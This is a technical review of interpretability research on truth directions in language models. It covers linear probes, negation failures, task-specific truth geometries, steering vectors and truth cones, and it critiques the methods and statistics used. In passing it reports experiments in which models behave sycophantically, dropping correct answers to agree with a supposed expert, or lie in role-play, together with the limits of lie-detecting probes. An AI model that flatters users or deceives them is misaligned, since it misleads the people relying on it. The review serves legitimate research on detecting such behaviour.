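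Two features would still fit Burns's estimate of two to eight candidates, and the researchers had written the second one into the prompt. They expect a model to have many more, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps it predict internet text. But when they looked for beliefs associated with a political stance, they found only inconsistent and inaccurate probes. Most of them blamed the messy experiment and still thought their hypothesis was 90% to 95% likely. It is therefore still unknown how many such features a model has without prompting.

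The same paper contains some evidence that different methods can find the same thing. In every setting tested, CCS and the simpler method that uses the direction of greatest variance agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would, so their mistakes must have overlapped.

### Probes that fail on negated statements

Two accurate probes can also disagree on ordinary sentences, without any planted distraction. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested CCS and a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann's post *Still no lie detector for LLMs* reports that both methods failed to generalise in very basic ways on LLaMA-30B, and that the classifier failed on statements containing "not". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues,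 2025) reports an accuracy loss of roughly 20%.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement as

μ + τt_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's topic and grammatical form, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only when the statement is affirmative, and it points the opposite way when the statement is negated.

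Bürger and colleagues describe t_P by this reversal, but it also has a natural meaning. The product τp is 1 exactly when the claim without "not" is true:

| Statement | τ: is the statement true? | τp: is the claim without "not" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |

A probe for τ and a probe for τp agree on every affirmative statement and disagree on every negated one, so training data made up of affirmative statements alone can't distinguish them.

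In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUC of 0.98. On topics left out of training, t_P had an AUC close to one for affirmative statements and close to zero for negated ones. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or", and German translations, revealed no other direction of comparable importance. Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions. After they removed both directions, a probe could still separate true from false statements about city locations, but it failed on other topics.

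Their comparison of methods also shows that classifiers with similar accuracy on one test can perform very differently on another. On unseen topics, logistic regression averaged 94.6% accuracy and a classifier built on t_G averaged 93.9%. The researchers then had the model play roles, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem, and tested both classifiers on 104 clear-cut lies and honest replies. The classifier built on t_G was still 94% accurate, but logistic regression fell to 79%. Its accuracy also varied considerably between training runs, so the direction it found must have depended on the sample of statements.

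The balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC near zero on negated statements, but those from the middle layers transferred well. In the same paper, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and t_G about 9%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P.

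These shares are enough to predict the failures, if t_G and t_P are roughly orthogonal and the probe points along the mean difference of its training data. For affirmative statements, that mean difference is proportional to t_G + t_P. The gap between the average scores of true and false statements is then proportional to

- |t_G|² + |t_P|² for affirmative statements
- |t_G|² − |t_P|² for negated statements.

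At layer 7 the two gaps are in the ratio 0.47 to −0.29, so the probe gets negated statements backwards. At layer 12 the second gap is zero and the probe should be at chance, and in later layers it should work. The direction t_G is present throughout, though weak at first. A failure to transfer therefore does not prove that the model lacks a shared direction, because the training set may not favor that direction over others.

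*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* attributes the early failures to surface features such as sentence polarity. But polarity alone cannot explain an AUC near zero, because all the negated statements have the same polarity. A probe that consistently ranks them backwards must be using information about whether the city and the country belong together. These experiments do not show whether the model recalled the fact or only associates the two names.

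The outcome probably depends on the model as well as the layer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the language model matters more than the type of probe, and tests transfer to negated statements on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It counts any AUC above 0.5 as success, which is too low a threshold to show that two probes track the same thing.

### True, false and neither

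A linear probe treats falsehood as the opposite of truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad dispute this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). They added a third class of statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," which a model cannot have learned to be true or false. Across 16 models and three datasets, probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these statements as one or the other. Two such probes could therefore agree on every real city but disagree on invented ones.

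Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained one probe to separate true statements from all others and another to separate false statements from all others. The cosines between the two directions were less negative than −1, the value they would have if truth and falsehood were exact opposites. The pair's effective rank, which is 1 for two directions on one line and 2 for two perpendicular ones, averaged 1.93 for their best method.

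This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the third class can produce the asymmetry by itself. Suppose that true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and invented ones at (0, 1), with equal numbers of each, so that truth and falsehood are exact opposites. The difference between the mean of the true statements and the mean of the rest is (1.5, −0.5), while the same difference for the false statements is (−1.5, −0.5). The cosine between these two directions is −0.8 rather than −1, and it would be 0 if the invented statements lay at (0, 3). The results support a separate signal for unfamiliar statements, but the model could still represent truth and falsehood on one axis.

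### Do different tasks have different truths?

Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven question-answering datasets, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and arithmetic. They labeled each example by whether the model's own answer was correct, which is not quite the same as whether a given statement is true. Most of the probes did much worse on other datasets than on their own, although probes transferred among three sets of factual questions. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59). They conclude that language models have several geometries of truth that cannot be reconciled.

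The probes do fail to transfer, but the geometric arguments for separate features are not convincing. A cosine just under 0.5 is not close to orthogonal in 3,584 dimensions, where random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The researchers also trained sparse probes, which give most coordinates a weight of zero, and found that most pairs shared less than 15% of their nonzero coordinates. But in Mennen's example of many noisy copies of one variable, two sparse probes could use entirely different copies and still agree on almost every statement.

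A third argument is based on the finding that the sum of the seven probes worked about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets. Azizian and colleagues reason that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. But if all seven probes were identical, their sum would be seven times one probe and would rank statements in the same order as that probe. The result is therefore compatible with complete overlap as well as with orthogonality.

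Their best evidence comes from training probes on six datasets and testing them on the seventh. These probes did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. Neither the best weighted sum of the six separate probes nor a more flexible classifier made of 16 small networks closed the gap. If all seven datasets shared a strong truth direction, training on six should have favoured that direction over the peculiarities of each dataset.

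Six datasets may still be too few. Ying and colleagues cite work by Liu and others in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% accuracy on new data, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. The labels may also matter, because whether a model answers correctly depends partly on how hard the question is. A probe could therefore learn signs of difficulty that differ between arithmetic and trivia.

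A probe may fail to transfer simply because the model has not worked out the answer, in which case no direction could transfer well. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, a probe trained on statements about two cities had an AUC of only about 0.6 on statements that required counting among five cities. Even a probe trained on the five-city statements reached only about 0.75, so the model may not have worked out whether they were true.

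The same paper found that the prompt changes the directions too. Probes trained with "Is the following correct?" before each statement had low cosine similarity to probes trained on the bare statements. With the question added, probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple facts about cities, which they had not done without it. So whether arithmetic and geography share a truth direction depends partly on what the model has been asked to do.

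*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports even smaller cosines between the correctness directions for three sets of questions. Across five models, none exceeded 0.31 and most were below 0.17. Ordinary cosines cannot establish the paper's claim that these directions occupy nearly independent subspaces. Ying and colleagues found that the probes for two kinds of truth had a cosine near zero even though one had an AUC of 0.99 on the other's data.

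### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues wrote or adapted five kinds of statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical claims, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgments. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four. This is much stronger evidence of something shared across the five kinds than good performance by a probe trained on all of them.

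The probes failed on two further datasets, with an AUC of about 0.55. The first tested sycophancy. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after a supposed expert had given an answer. They counted it as a lie when the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the expert. They paired each lie with a case in which the expert had favoured the model's original answer. A probe trained on the sycophancy data itself scored above 0.95, so the activations did separate the two cases. However, that probe might have been detecting the conflict with the user rather than the truth of the answer.

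Chat training seems to affect how much sycophancy differs from the other kinds of truth. Probes for those other kinds had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, before it was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 in the chat version. For two Qwen models, the difference appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so it depends partly on how they fit the probe.

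The second dataset inverted the user's expectations with a prompt that told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The researchers counted true statements as lies because they went against this request. On this dataset, a probe for literal truth should therefore have an AUC near 0, and a probe for honesty in the researchers' sense should have an AUC near 1. The five kinds of probe had AUCs near 0.5, so they tracked neither. A probe trained on the inverted data had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, which suggests that it partly tracked literal truth with the sign reversed.

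*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes on characters who assert falsehoods. All eight are linear, and they differ most in their training data. One of them can struggle in a chat setting because it was trained on bare factual statements.

Ying and colleagues tested how well two measures of similarity between probes explain transfer, meaning how well one probe works on the other's data. The ordinary cosine accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer. The covariance-weighted cosine, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores, accounted for 98%. In simulations with five kinds of distribution, the covariance-weighted cosine always accounted for at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine sometimes accounted for only 1%.

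The paper leaves a theoretical explanation to future work, but much of the fit follows from algebra. Suppose that A is the probe being transferred and B is the best linear probe for the test data. Then Σw_B is proportional to the mean difference Δ on those data, as it is for the Fisher discriminant. The numerator of the covariance-weighted cosine, w_AᵀΣw_B, is therefore proportional to w_AᵀΔ, the gap between A's average scores for true and false statements. Dividing by the spread of the scores gives

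covariance-weighted cosine = (A's correlation with the labels) / (B's correlation with the labels)

AUC also measures how well A's scores separate the labels, so the two measures have to rise and fall together. The 98% figure is good evidence that the ordinary cosine is the wrong measure, but it adds little to the transfer results as evidence about how many features there are.

### What a jointly trained probe shows

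Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, including sycophancy and inverted expectations, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one dataset often fails to recover it. Such a direction clearly exists, but it need not correspond to a single variable in the model.

Suppose there are ten kinds of statement and the model stores the truth of each kind in its own coordinate. For a statement of the third kind, the third coordinate is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and the others are zero. A probe trained on one kind reads that kind's coordinate and performs at chance on the other nine kinds. A probe trained on all ten kinds adds up the coordinates and classifies every statement correctly. This model has a perfect general truth direction even though its ten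 truth variables have nothing in common. With thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can easily combine ten such variables.

The inverted dataset makes a sum of this kind plausible. The joint probe has to score true statements higher in ordinary text and lower when the prompt asks for dishonesty. It could do this by adding a direction for literal truth to a stronger direction that carries the opposite signal and varies only when the model is pretending. The resulting probe would not track literal truth or show that the model represents honesty in general. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be combinations of specific ones.

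Training a probe without one kind of statement, then testing it on that kind, would distinguish the two possibilities. In the example with ten coordinates, a probe trained on nine kinds is at chance on the tenth, whereas a probe for a variable common to all ten should still work. The direction t_G passed a similar test on unseen topics and on lies told in role-play. Among the five kinds of truth, even probes trained on a single kind passed. The joint probe was trained on examples of sycophancy and inverted expectations, so its success on those doesn't distinguish the two possibilities.

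### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues propose that a model has truth directions at every level of generality, from those that work on all kinds of statement to those that work on one. To find them, they used a two-stage version of INLP, which they call Stratified INLP:

1. Train a probe on all the datasets together, ablate its direction, and repeat to obtain several orthogonal general directions. Remove directions shared by subsets of the datasets in the same way.
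2. In what remains, run INLP on each dataset separately.

The first five general directions had high accuracy on every dataset. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on a test in which a model lies about insider trading. The directions from the second stage remained accurate on their own datasets but were mostly near chance on the others, so the activations must contain information that separates true from false in only one dataset. That information may be a subtle cue rather than a special kind of truth. A language model generated most of the statements, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have introduced such cues. For example, false logical claims might share a turn of phrase that false claims about fiction lack.

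Another experiment used LEACE to erase one kind of truth and then retrained the probes. Probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data but no longer transferred to some of the rest. If all five kinds had exactly the same mean difference, erasing one would have erased the others. But even a slight difference in angle can leave enough for a probe to use. For example, if two kinds of truth have spherical clusters 12 standard deviations apart, and their mean differences have a cosine of 0.95, erasing the first leaves the clusters of the second 3.7 standard deviations apart, enough for an AUC above 0.99. So the five kinds could be very similar and still produce this result.

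Ying and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 8B along these directions. They paired the correct answer to each of 1,024 factual questions with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They then measured how much steering changed the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. Directions specific to one dataset changed this difference by +0.05 on average, raising the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by about 5%. The general direction changed it by −0.07, lowering the odds by about 7%.

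General and specific directions therefore affect the model differently, so by the strictest practical standard they are not the same feature. But the effects are small, and the comparison favours the specific directions. Most of them came from datasets of facts, and the test questions were also factual, while the general direction also had to fit the sycophancy data. The specific direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Steering on sycophancy questions might have reversed the ranking.

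### Are the general directions distinct?

Like Roger's twenty directions, the five general directions could be distinct features or different ways of separating the same two groups of statements. Ying and colleagues report each direction's accuracy but not the correlations between the directions' scores, although they had already developed the right measure for comparing probes from different datasets.

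Any two accurate probes agree on most statements, whatever else they track, so the correlations would have to be calculated separately for true statements and for false ones. Values near one would mean that the five probes share their errors as well as their successes, as noisy copies of one variable do.

Adding the scores together would be a useful check, as it would be for Roger's probes. For example, if five probes were each 85% accurate on logical claims and their errors were independent and normally distributed, their summed score would be about 99% accurate.

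Even if the directions' errors were independent, there could still be a single truth axis plus noise. To distinguish that from several features, Ying and colleagues would need to leave out one dataset, such as sycophancy, when finding the five directions, and then report how each direction labels the examples in it. If one direction identified sycophantic answers and another did not, the two would be different features for anyone trying to detect lies. If all five succeeded and failed on the same examples, whichever dataset was left out, there would be little reason to count them as more than one feature.

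## Whether the model uses the directions that probes find

A probe can detect truth in a model's activations even if the model's later layers never use that information. To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the activations along it while the model is running and observe the output. They can steer the model by adding a vector to the activations, or ablate the direction by removing it at every layer. These interventions have produced even larger sets of orthogonal directions than probing has. In one small language model, more than 800 orthogonal vectors each make the model write code. As with Roger's twenty probes, this doesn't show that the model has that many features.

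### Reading a direction and changing it

Suppose a user asks a model whether a statement is true, and we measure the log-odds of "Yes" against "No". Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the log-odds by about g·v, where g is the gradient, which lists how fast the log-odds rise as each coordinate of the activation increases.

A probe's accuracy depends on how the activations vary from one statement to the next, while g depends on what the later layers do with an activation. A probe can therefore be perfectly accurate but useless for steering if it reads a copy of the truth that no later layer uses, as probe D did. Steering can also work along a coordinate that is useless for reading, because the later layers respond strongly to it but it hardly varies in ordinary text.

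An output has only one gradient on a given prompt, so a single direction always has the greatest effect for its length, however many features influence the output. Suppose the log-odds of "Yes" are a + b, where a and b are again the model's own judgement and popular opinion, each on its own axis. The gradient, and therefore the best steering direction, is (1, 1), even though the model has two features.

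Many orthogonal vectors can steer the model through one feature. If the later layers read the average of twenty coordinates, adding to any one of them raises the average. Any vector with a positive dot product with g raises the log-odds, and a longer vector can make up for a smaller cosine with g. By the same geometry that limits orthogonal probes, k orthogonal vectors can each have the same effect as a vector along g if they are √k times as long.

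*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* calls a steering vector a control handle if it reliably changes behaviour. Calling it a variable in the model's computation requires more evidence, such as showing that it works on new kinds of text and that interventions on it combine properly with the model's other computations.

### The best probe and the best steering vector

In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the direction that reads truth best also changes it best. They compared a family of directions:

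w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the mean difference, Σ_W is the covariance within each class and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w_λ corrects heavily for correlated noise, as the Fisher discriminant does. As λ grows, the correction weakens and w_λ turns towards Δ. In the example from Haufe and colleagues where the best probe has weights (1, 2) and Δ points along (1, 0), the angle between w_λ and Δ is 63 degrees at λ = 0, 22 degrees when λ equals the average variance per coordinate, and 3 degrees at ten times that value.

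Sadeghi and Becker used chat versions of LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They computed each direction from part of TruthfulQA and tested it on the remaining questions. Steering with a longer vector disturbs a model more, so they compared the directions at lengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences by the same small amount. They measured the effect on truthfulness as the rise in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to that of the most likely false one.

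In all three models, probing worked best when λ was near the average variance, and steering worked best much closer to the mean difference. The table compares the steering effect of the probe at λ equal to the average variance with that of the mean difference:

| Model | AUC of the best probe | Probe's effect as a share of the mean difference's | Share predicted from the cosine | Share when probing and steering used matched texts |
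|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.96 | 21% | 38% | 29% |
| Qwen | 0.96 | 25% | 33% | 19% |
| Gemma | 0.97 | 64% | 33% | 130% |

In LLaMA, steering along the mean difference raised the likelihood of the true answer, relative to the best false one, by about 40%, while steering along the probe direction raised it by about 7%. For truthfulness, no direction in the family steered clearly better than the mean difference. The largest improvement over it, 9.6% in Qwen, was just below the 10% threshold that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. Yet the mean difference was a poor probe, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.89 across truthfulness and a second concept, sentiment.

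The predictions in the fourth column assume that only the component along the mean difference changes the answer. The probe directions should then steer weakly, because they had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference and, with the side effect held fixed, could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long. The predictions are roughly right for LLaMA and Qwen but much too low for Gemma, where something orthogonal to the mean difference must also have raised the score.

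Gemma's result also depended on the prompt. In the main experiment, the steering prompts contained an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. When Sadeghi and Becker removed it, the mean difference lost two thirds of its effect in Gemma, and the probe direction steered better. Even then, the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best probes did. The same ordering held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. There is therefore good evidence that the best steering directions differ from the best probes, but the size of the probe's disadvantage in steering varies a lot.

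A single truth variable with correlated noise can also produce this separation, as in Haufe and colleagues' example, so it doesn't mean that the model has one feature for reading and another for steering. The result supports Burns's suggestion of taking the difference between the means of the two groups that CCS finds. It also suggests how Roger's twenty probes would behave as steering vectors. Because they are mutually orthogonal, their average cosine with the mean difference is at most 0.22. If only that component mattered, they would on average have at most 22% of the mean difference's effect at equal length.

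Trained probes can still steer a model to some extent. Cho and colleagues added a correctness probe's weight vector to Qwen2 7B's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered 617 TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the vector subtracted at full strength and 52% with it added. Random and orthogonal vectors of the same length changed the error rate by less than one point over the same range of strengths. The model therefore responds to something along the probe's direction, though a nine-point change leaves most answers as they were. Cho and colleagues note that this result concerns one direction at one layer and doesn't indicate how many dimensions the mechanism occupies.

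### Vectors that later layers ignore

Different vectors can have the same effect because later layers ignore part of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the argument as follows:

1. To first order, adding v to an activation changes the model's scores for all possible next tokens by Jv. J, the Jacobian, is a matrix with one gradient for each token.
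2. Suppose that some vector n satisfies Jn = 0, so that the later layers ignore it.
3. Then J(v + n) = Jv, and the vectors v and v + n have the same effect.
4. Any multiple of n works equally well, so infinitely many steering vectors produce the same output.

They conclude that a steering vector's effect on behaviour does not show which direction represents a concept. If adding or subtracting a vector n does not change the effect of a steering vector v, and n is orthogonal to v and has the same length, then v + n and v − n have the same effect but are orthogonal to each other. Two orthogonal steering vectors can therefore act through a single feature. Vectors like n, which do not affect behaviour, play the same role in steering as flat directions do in probing.

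The argument depends on there being a vector that has no effect on later layers for any prompt. These models have far more vocabulary tokens than activation dimensions, so J could in principle respond to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the space of vectors with no effect from the activations on 200 prompts. At the three layers they examined, the activations varied appreciably in about 60 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5 3B. They assumed that the remaining dimensions had no effect.

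This estimate uses two hundred activations, which can vary around their average in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 90% of Qwen's dimensions would look empty whatever the model was like. It also measures the directions in which activations vary rather than the directions that later layers respond to, and the two can differ greatly, as they did in GPT-2's final layer. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the two coincide.

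Their main test compared steering along v with steering along v plus a random unit vector orthogonal to it. For each of five traits, including truthfulness, they derived v from 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and scored the models' answers with pre-trained classifiers. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. For truthfulness, the average d over ten random vectors was 0.09 in both models.

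Adding a unit vector is a weak test if v is long. If v had a length of 10, adding an orthogonal unit vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees and lengthen it by 0.5%. v and the sum would have nearly the same effect in almost any model, whether or not the model has an ignored space. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers the language a model writes in, avoids this problem by scaling its random control vectors to match the length of the steering intervention.

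Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested vectors of matched length and got a different result. Adding an orthogonal vector as long as v moved the next-token scores 54% to 105% as far as adding v did. For truthfulness, the figure was 59% in Llama and 105% in Qwen. These random directions evidently affect what later layers compute.

They interpret the same data as support for equivalence, because v and v + n gave outputs closer together than v and an unrelated random vector did. The ratio of the two distances ranged from 0.47 to 0.73. But v and v + n are |v| apart, while v and a random vector of the same length are about √2|v| apart. If the distance between outputs were simply proportional to the distance between vectors, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. The lower ratios in Llama are consistent with v simply having more effect than a random vector.

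The tests show that whether two vectors have the same effect depends on which output one measures. Only a vector's component along g affects a single score, such as a classifier's rating for truthfulness, so nearly every random vector barely changes that score. The same vector can change much else about the text. Even the trait scores were not always stable. With prompts like those used to build the vectors, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance should normally make it smaller.

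Another comparison used two vectors from different methods, the mean difference and the direction of greatest variance. The most striking pair, for sentiment in Llama, had a cosine of −0.54 (an angle of 123 degrees), but Cohen's d between the outputs steered with each vector was only 0.19. The vectors may have had the same effect, since both could still lie within 62 degrees of the gradient. Or neither may have had much effect, in which case their scores would be similar whatever the angle between them. Distinguishing these explanations would require the score without steering, because the comparison only measures the difference between the two vectors' scores. The direction of greatest variance also has an arbitrary sign, so there was no reason to expect it to push sentiment the same way as the mean difference.

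The null-space argument is still a good reason not to count steering vectors as features. The experiments show much less about how large the ignored space is in these models.

### More than 800 vectors that produce code

A more demanding demonstration came in 2024 from an experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. Its starting point was a vector of length 7 that made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. The procedure for finding more vectors was:

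1. Steer with the original vector on one prompt and record the activation at layer 16, averaged over the tokens.
2. Train a new vector so that adding it at layer 8 produces nearly the same average at layer 16.
3. After every training step, remove the new vector's components along the original and all the vectors found before it.
4. Repeat with another vector.

The procedure works like recursive CCS, but it optimizes each new steering vector to reproduce the original's effect instead of to separate true from false. It produced 1,558 vectors before their lengths shrank towards zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, usually in Python but occasionally in another language such as JavaScript. The effect also carried over to other prompts.

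The new vectors were about 20 long, much longer than the original. When the experimenter shortened some of them to length 7, they no longer produced code. The first-order rule predicts this extra length. If 800 orthogonal vectors of length 20 all have the same effect, their cosines with the gradient can be at most 0.035. A vector of length 0.7 along the gradient would then have the same effect as each of them.

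This rule is incomplete, because averages of the vectors did not reliably produce code. The average of the first two sometimes produced code and sometimes a refusal. The average of the first twenty produced only the refusal that the model would have given without steering. If code appeared whenever g·v passed a threshold, any average of vectors above the threshold would also pass it and produce code. The same is true of any other linear score, so these results rule out a threshold on any single linear score.

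The averages were also much shorter, because the average of n orthogonal vectors of length 20 has length 20/√n, which is 4.5 for twenty vectors. Scaling the averages back up by √n, as one reader suggested, made the model produce code again. This pattern would fit an effect that grows with the square of a vector's length, equally in all directions of some large subspace. Averaging twenty vectors would cut such an effect to a twentieth, and rescaling would restore it. If so, the negative of each vector should also make the model produce code, which would be easy to check.

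A follow-up applied the vectors at layer 8 on a new prompt, a question about feeding a cat, and compared the resulting activations at layer 16. The vectors were orthogonal at layer 8, but the activations they produced at layer 16 were nearly parallel. Random vectors produced activations with much lower cosines. The vectors found last produced less parallel activations and also produced code less reliably. Some convergence was inevitable because the vectors were trained to match activations at layer 16, but the training had not used the cat prompt.

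Many directions at layer 8 therefore lead to nearly the same state at layer 16. Counting each effective vector as a feature would give over 800 features at layer 8, but close to one at layer 16. This favours Burns's view that orthogonal directions can be functionally equivalent. It is also some evidence against the suggestion that each vector promotes a different word typical of code and the model then carries on writing code. If that were so, the activations at layer 16 would probably have differed more.

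However, a shared state could contain several variables. When a model is about to write code, its layer-16 activation might represent the programming language, the format and the topic together. One could look for a single direction at layer 16 whose ablation stops all 800 vectors from working. If ablating a candidate direction stopped only some of them, more than one variable would be involved.

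The experiment also doesn't show that the model uses the 800 directions when it writes code without steering. Their unusual length suggests that they may push activations outside the range the model normally produces. Measuring how far ordinary code-writing activations extend along them would show whether they do. Truth probes, by contrast, are trained on ordinary activations, so their scores vary in normal use, but the later layers might not respond to the directions the probes find.

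### Cones of truth directions

For truth itself, the closest thing to a large set of steering vectors is a concept cone. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, introduced the idea to describe how chat models refuse requests. They take k orthogonal unit vectors, b₁ to b_k, and consider every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_kb_k

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. The set is a concept cone if every direction in it has the desired effect. Negative coefficients are excluded because subtracting one of the vectors could cancel the effect of adding another.

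A cone can arise from a single gradient, g. If five orthogonal vectors each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with g, all their non-negative combinations also have a positive dot product with g. The combination with equal coefficients points exactly along g, and the basis vectors at the edges have about 45% of its effect. If there is only one feature, a cone should therefore be strongest in the middle and weakest at its edges. Similarly, Wollschläger and colleagues found that the basis vectors tended to fail first as they increased the number of dimensions.

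Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, searched for truth cones in five chat models. They gave each model simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and animals, and restricted its answer to "Yes" or "No". Gradient descent then looked for orthogonal vectors that met three conditions:

- adding the vector makes the model answer "Yes" to false statements
- ablating it makes the model answer "No" to true statements
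- ablating it hardly changes the model's responses to ordinary instructions.

They sampled 64 random combinations from each cone and measured how often ablation turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. The average percentages were:

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
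| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In the three larger models, even five-dimensional cones worked almost every time. Yu and colleagues infer that several directions can influence truthfulness independently, and that larger models have cones with more dimensions. Part of the difference between models may come from the search for cones. In the 3B Qwen model, the four-dimensional cone did much better than the two-dimensional one. But (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and (b₃ + b₄)/√2 are orthogonal and lie inside the four-dimensional cone, so they span a two-dimensional cone that should work about as well, and the search probably missed it.

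Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the mean difference. In Gemma 2 9B, the first basis vector had a cosine of 0.12 to 0.23 with the mean difference, depending on the size of the cone, while the cosines of all the others were around one billionth. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the mean difference captures only one facet of truth. But unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02. Values this small are rounding errors around exact zero, which suggests that the procedure itself made these vectors orthogonal to the mean difference.

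This orthogonality makes it less likely that the cones concern truth. If a vector is orthogonal to the mean difference, true and false statements have the same average component along it. Ablating the vector therefore shifts both groups' averages equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged, at least at the layer where the mean difference was computed. The ablation could still push the model towards "No" for every statement.

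The task could not detect such a push, because the correct answer to a true statement was always "Yes". A vector that represents agreement would meet the search's conditions as well as one that represents truth. Changing the answer words to "true" and "false" made no significant difference, and when unrestricted, the models sometimes answered with equivalents of "Yes" and "No" in other languages. So the vectors are not tied to particular English words, but agreement and truth still coincided. Asking "Is this statement false?" would separate them, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "No".

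Yu and colleagues failed to find a meaningful cone for sentiment, so the method does not produce one for every concept. Their results are good evidence that many orthogonal directions can change a yes-or-no answer, but weak evidence that a model has several truth-like features.

In another experiment, Cho and colleagues looked for a small subspace in which exchanging the components of a correct and an incorrect answer flips the prediction of correctness. Across five models, the exchange worked best with one to five dimensions, and they conclude that at most five carry the causal effect. This is compatible with a much larger set of orthogonal steering vectors, because they searched for the few most useful dimensions. The result also doesn't give the number of features, because when the output depends on a + b, exchanging one dimension is enough to flip it, even though a and b are different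 variables.

### Orthogonal and independent directions

The basis vectors of a cone are orthogonal, but their effects on the model may still depend on one another. Ablating one vector doesn't change an activation's component along an orthogonal one at the same point in the network, but later layers compute their output from the altered activation, so the other component can change there. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either of two orthogonal refusal directions reduced the other's presence in later layers.

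They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one throughout the network does not change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer they examined. In practice, they searched for directions that keep these changes small.

Suppose a model first stores whether a statement is true in coordinate 1, and a later layer copies this into coordinate 2. The two directions are orthogonal, and steering along either can change the answer. But ablating coordinate 1 from the first layer onward also removes the information from coordinate 2, so the two are part of one causal chain. If the model instead computes each coordinate separately from the text, ablating one leaves the other intact, and each can affect the answer independently.

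A model can compute directions by separate routes even when they represent the same feature. If it writes each of Mennen's noisy copies directly from X, ablating one doesn't change the others. The copies are then representationally independent, apart from small changes in cosine because ablation shortens the activation. But they divide statements in practically the same way, so by Burns's standard they are one feature.

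The condition can also fail for two distinct features. A model might compute whether a statement is true and then use the result to estimate whether most people would accept it. Ablating the first feature would change the second, so the two would fail the test for independence. They would still differ on popular misconceptions, which are the statements that matter for finding out what the model represents as true.

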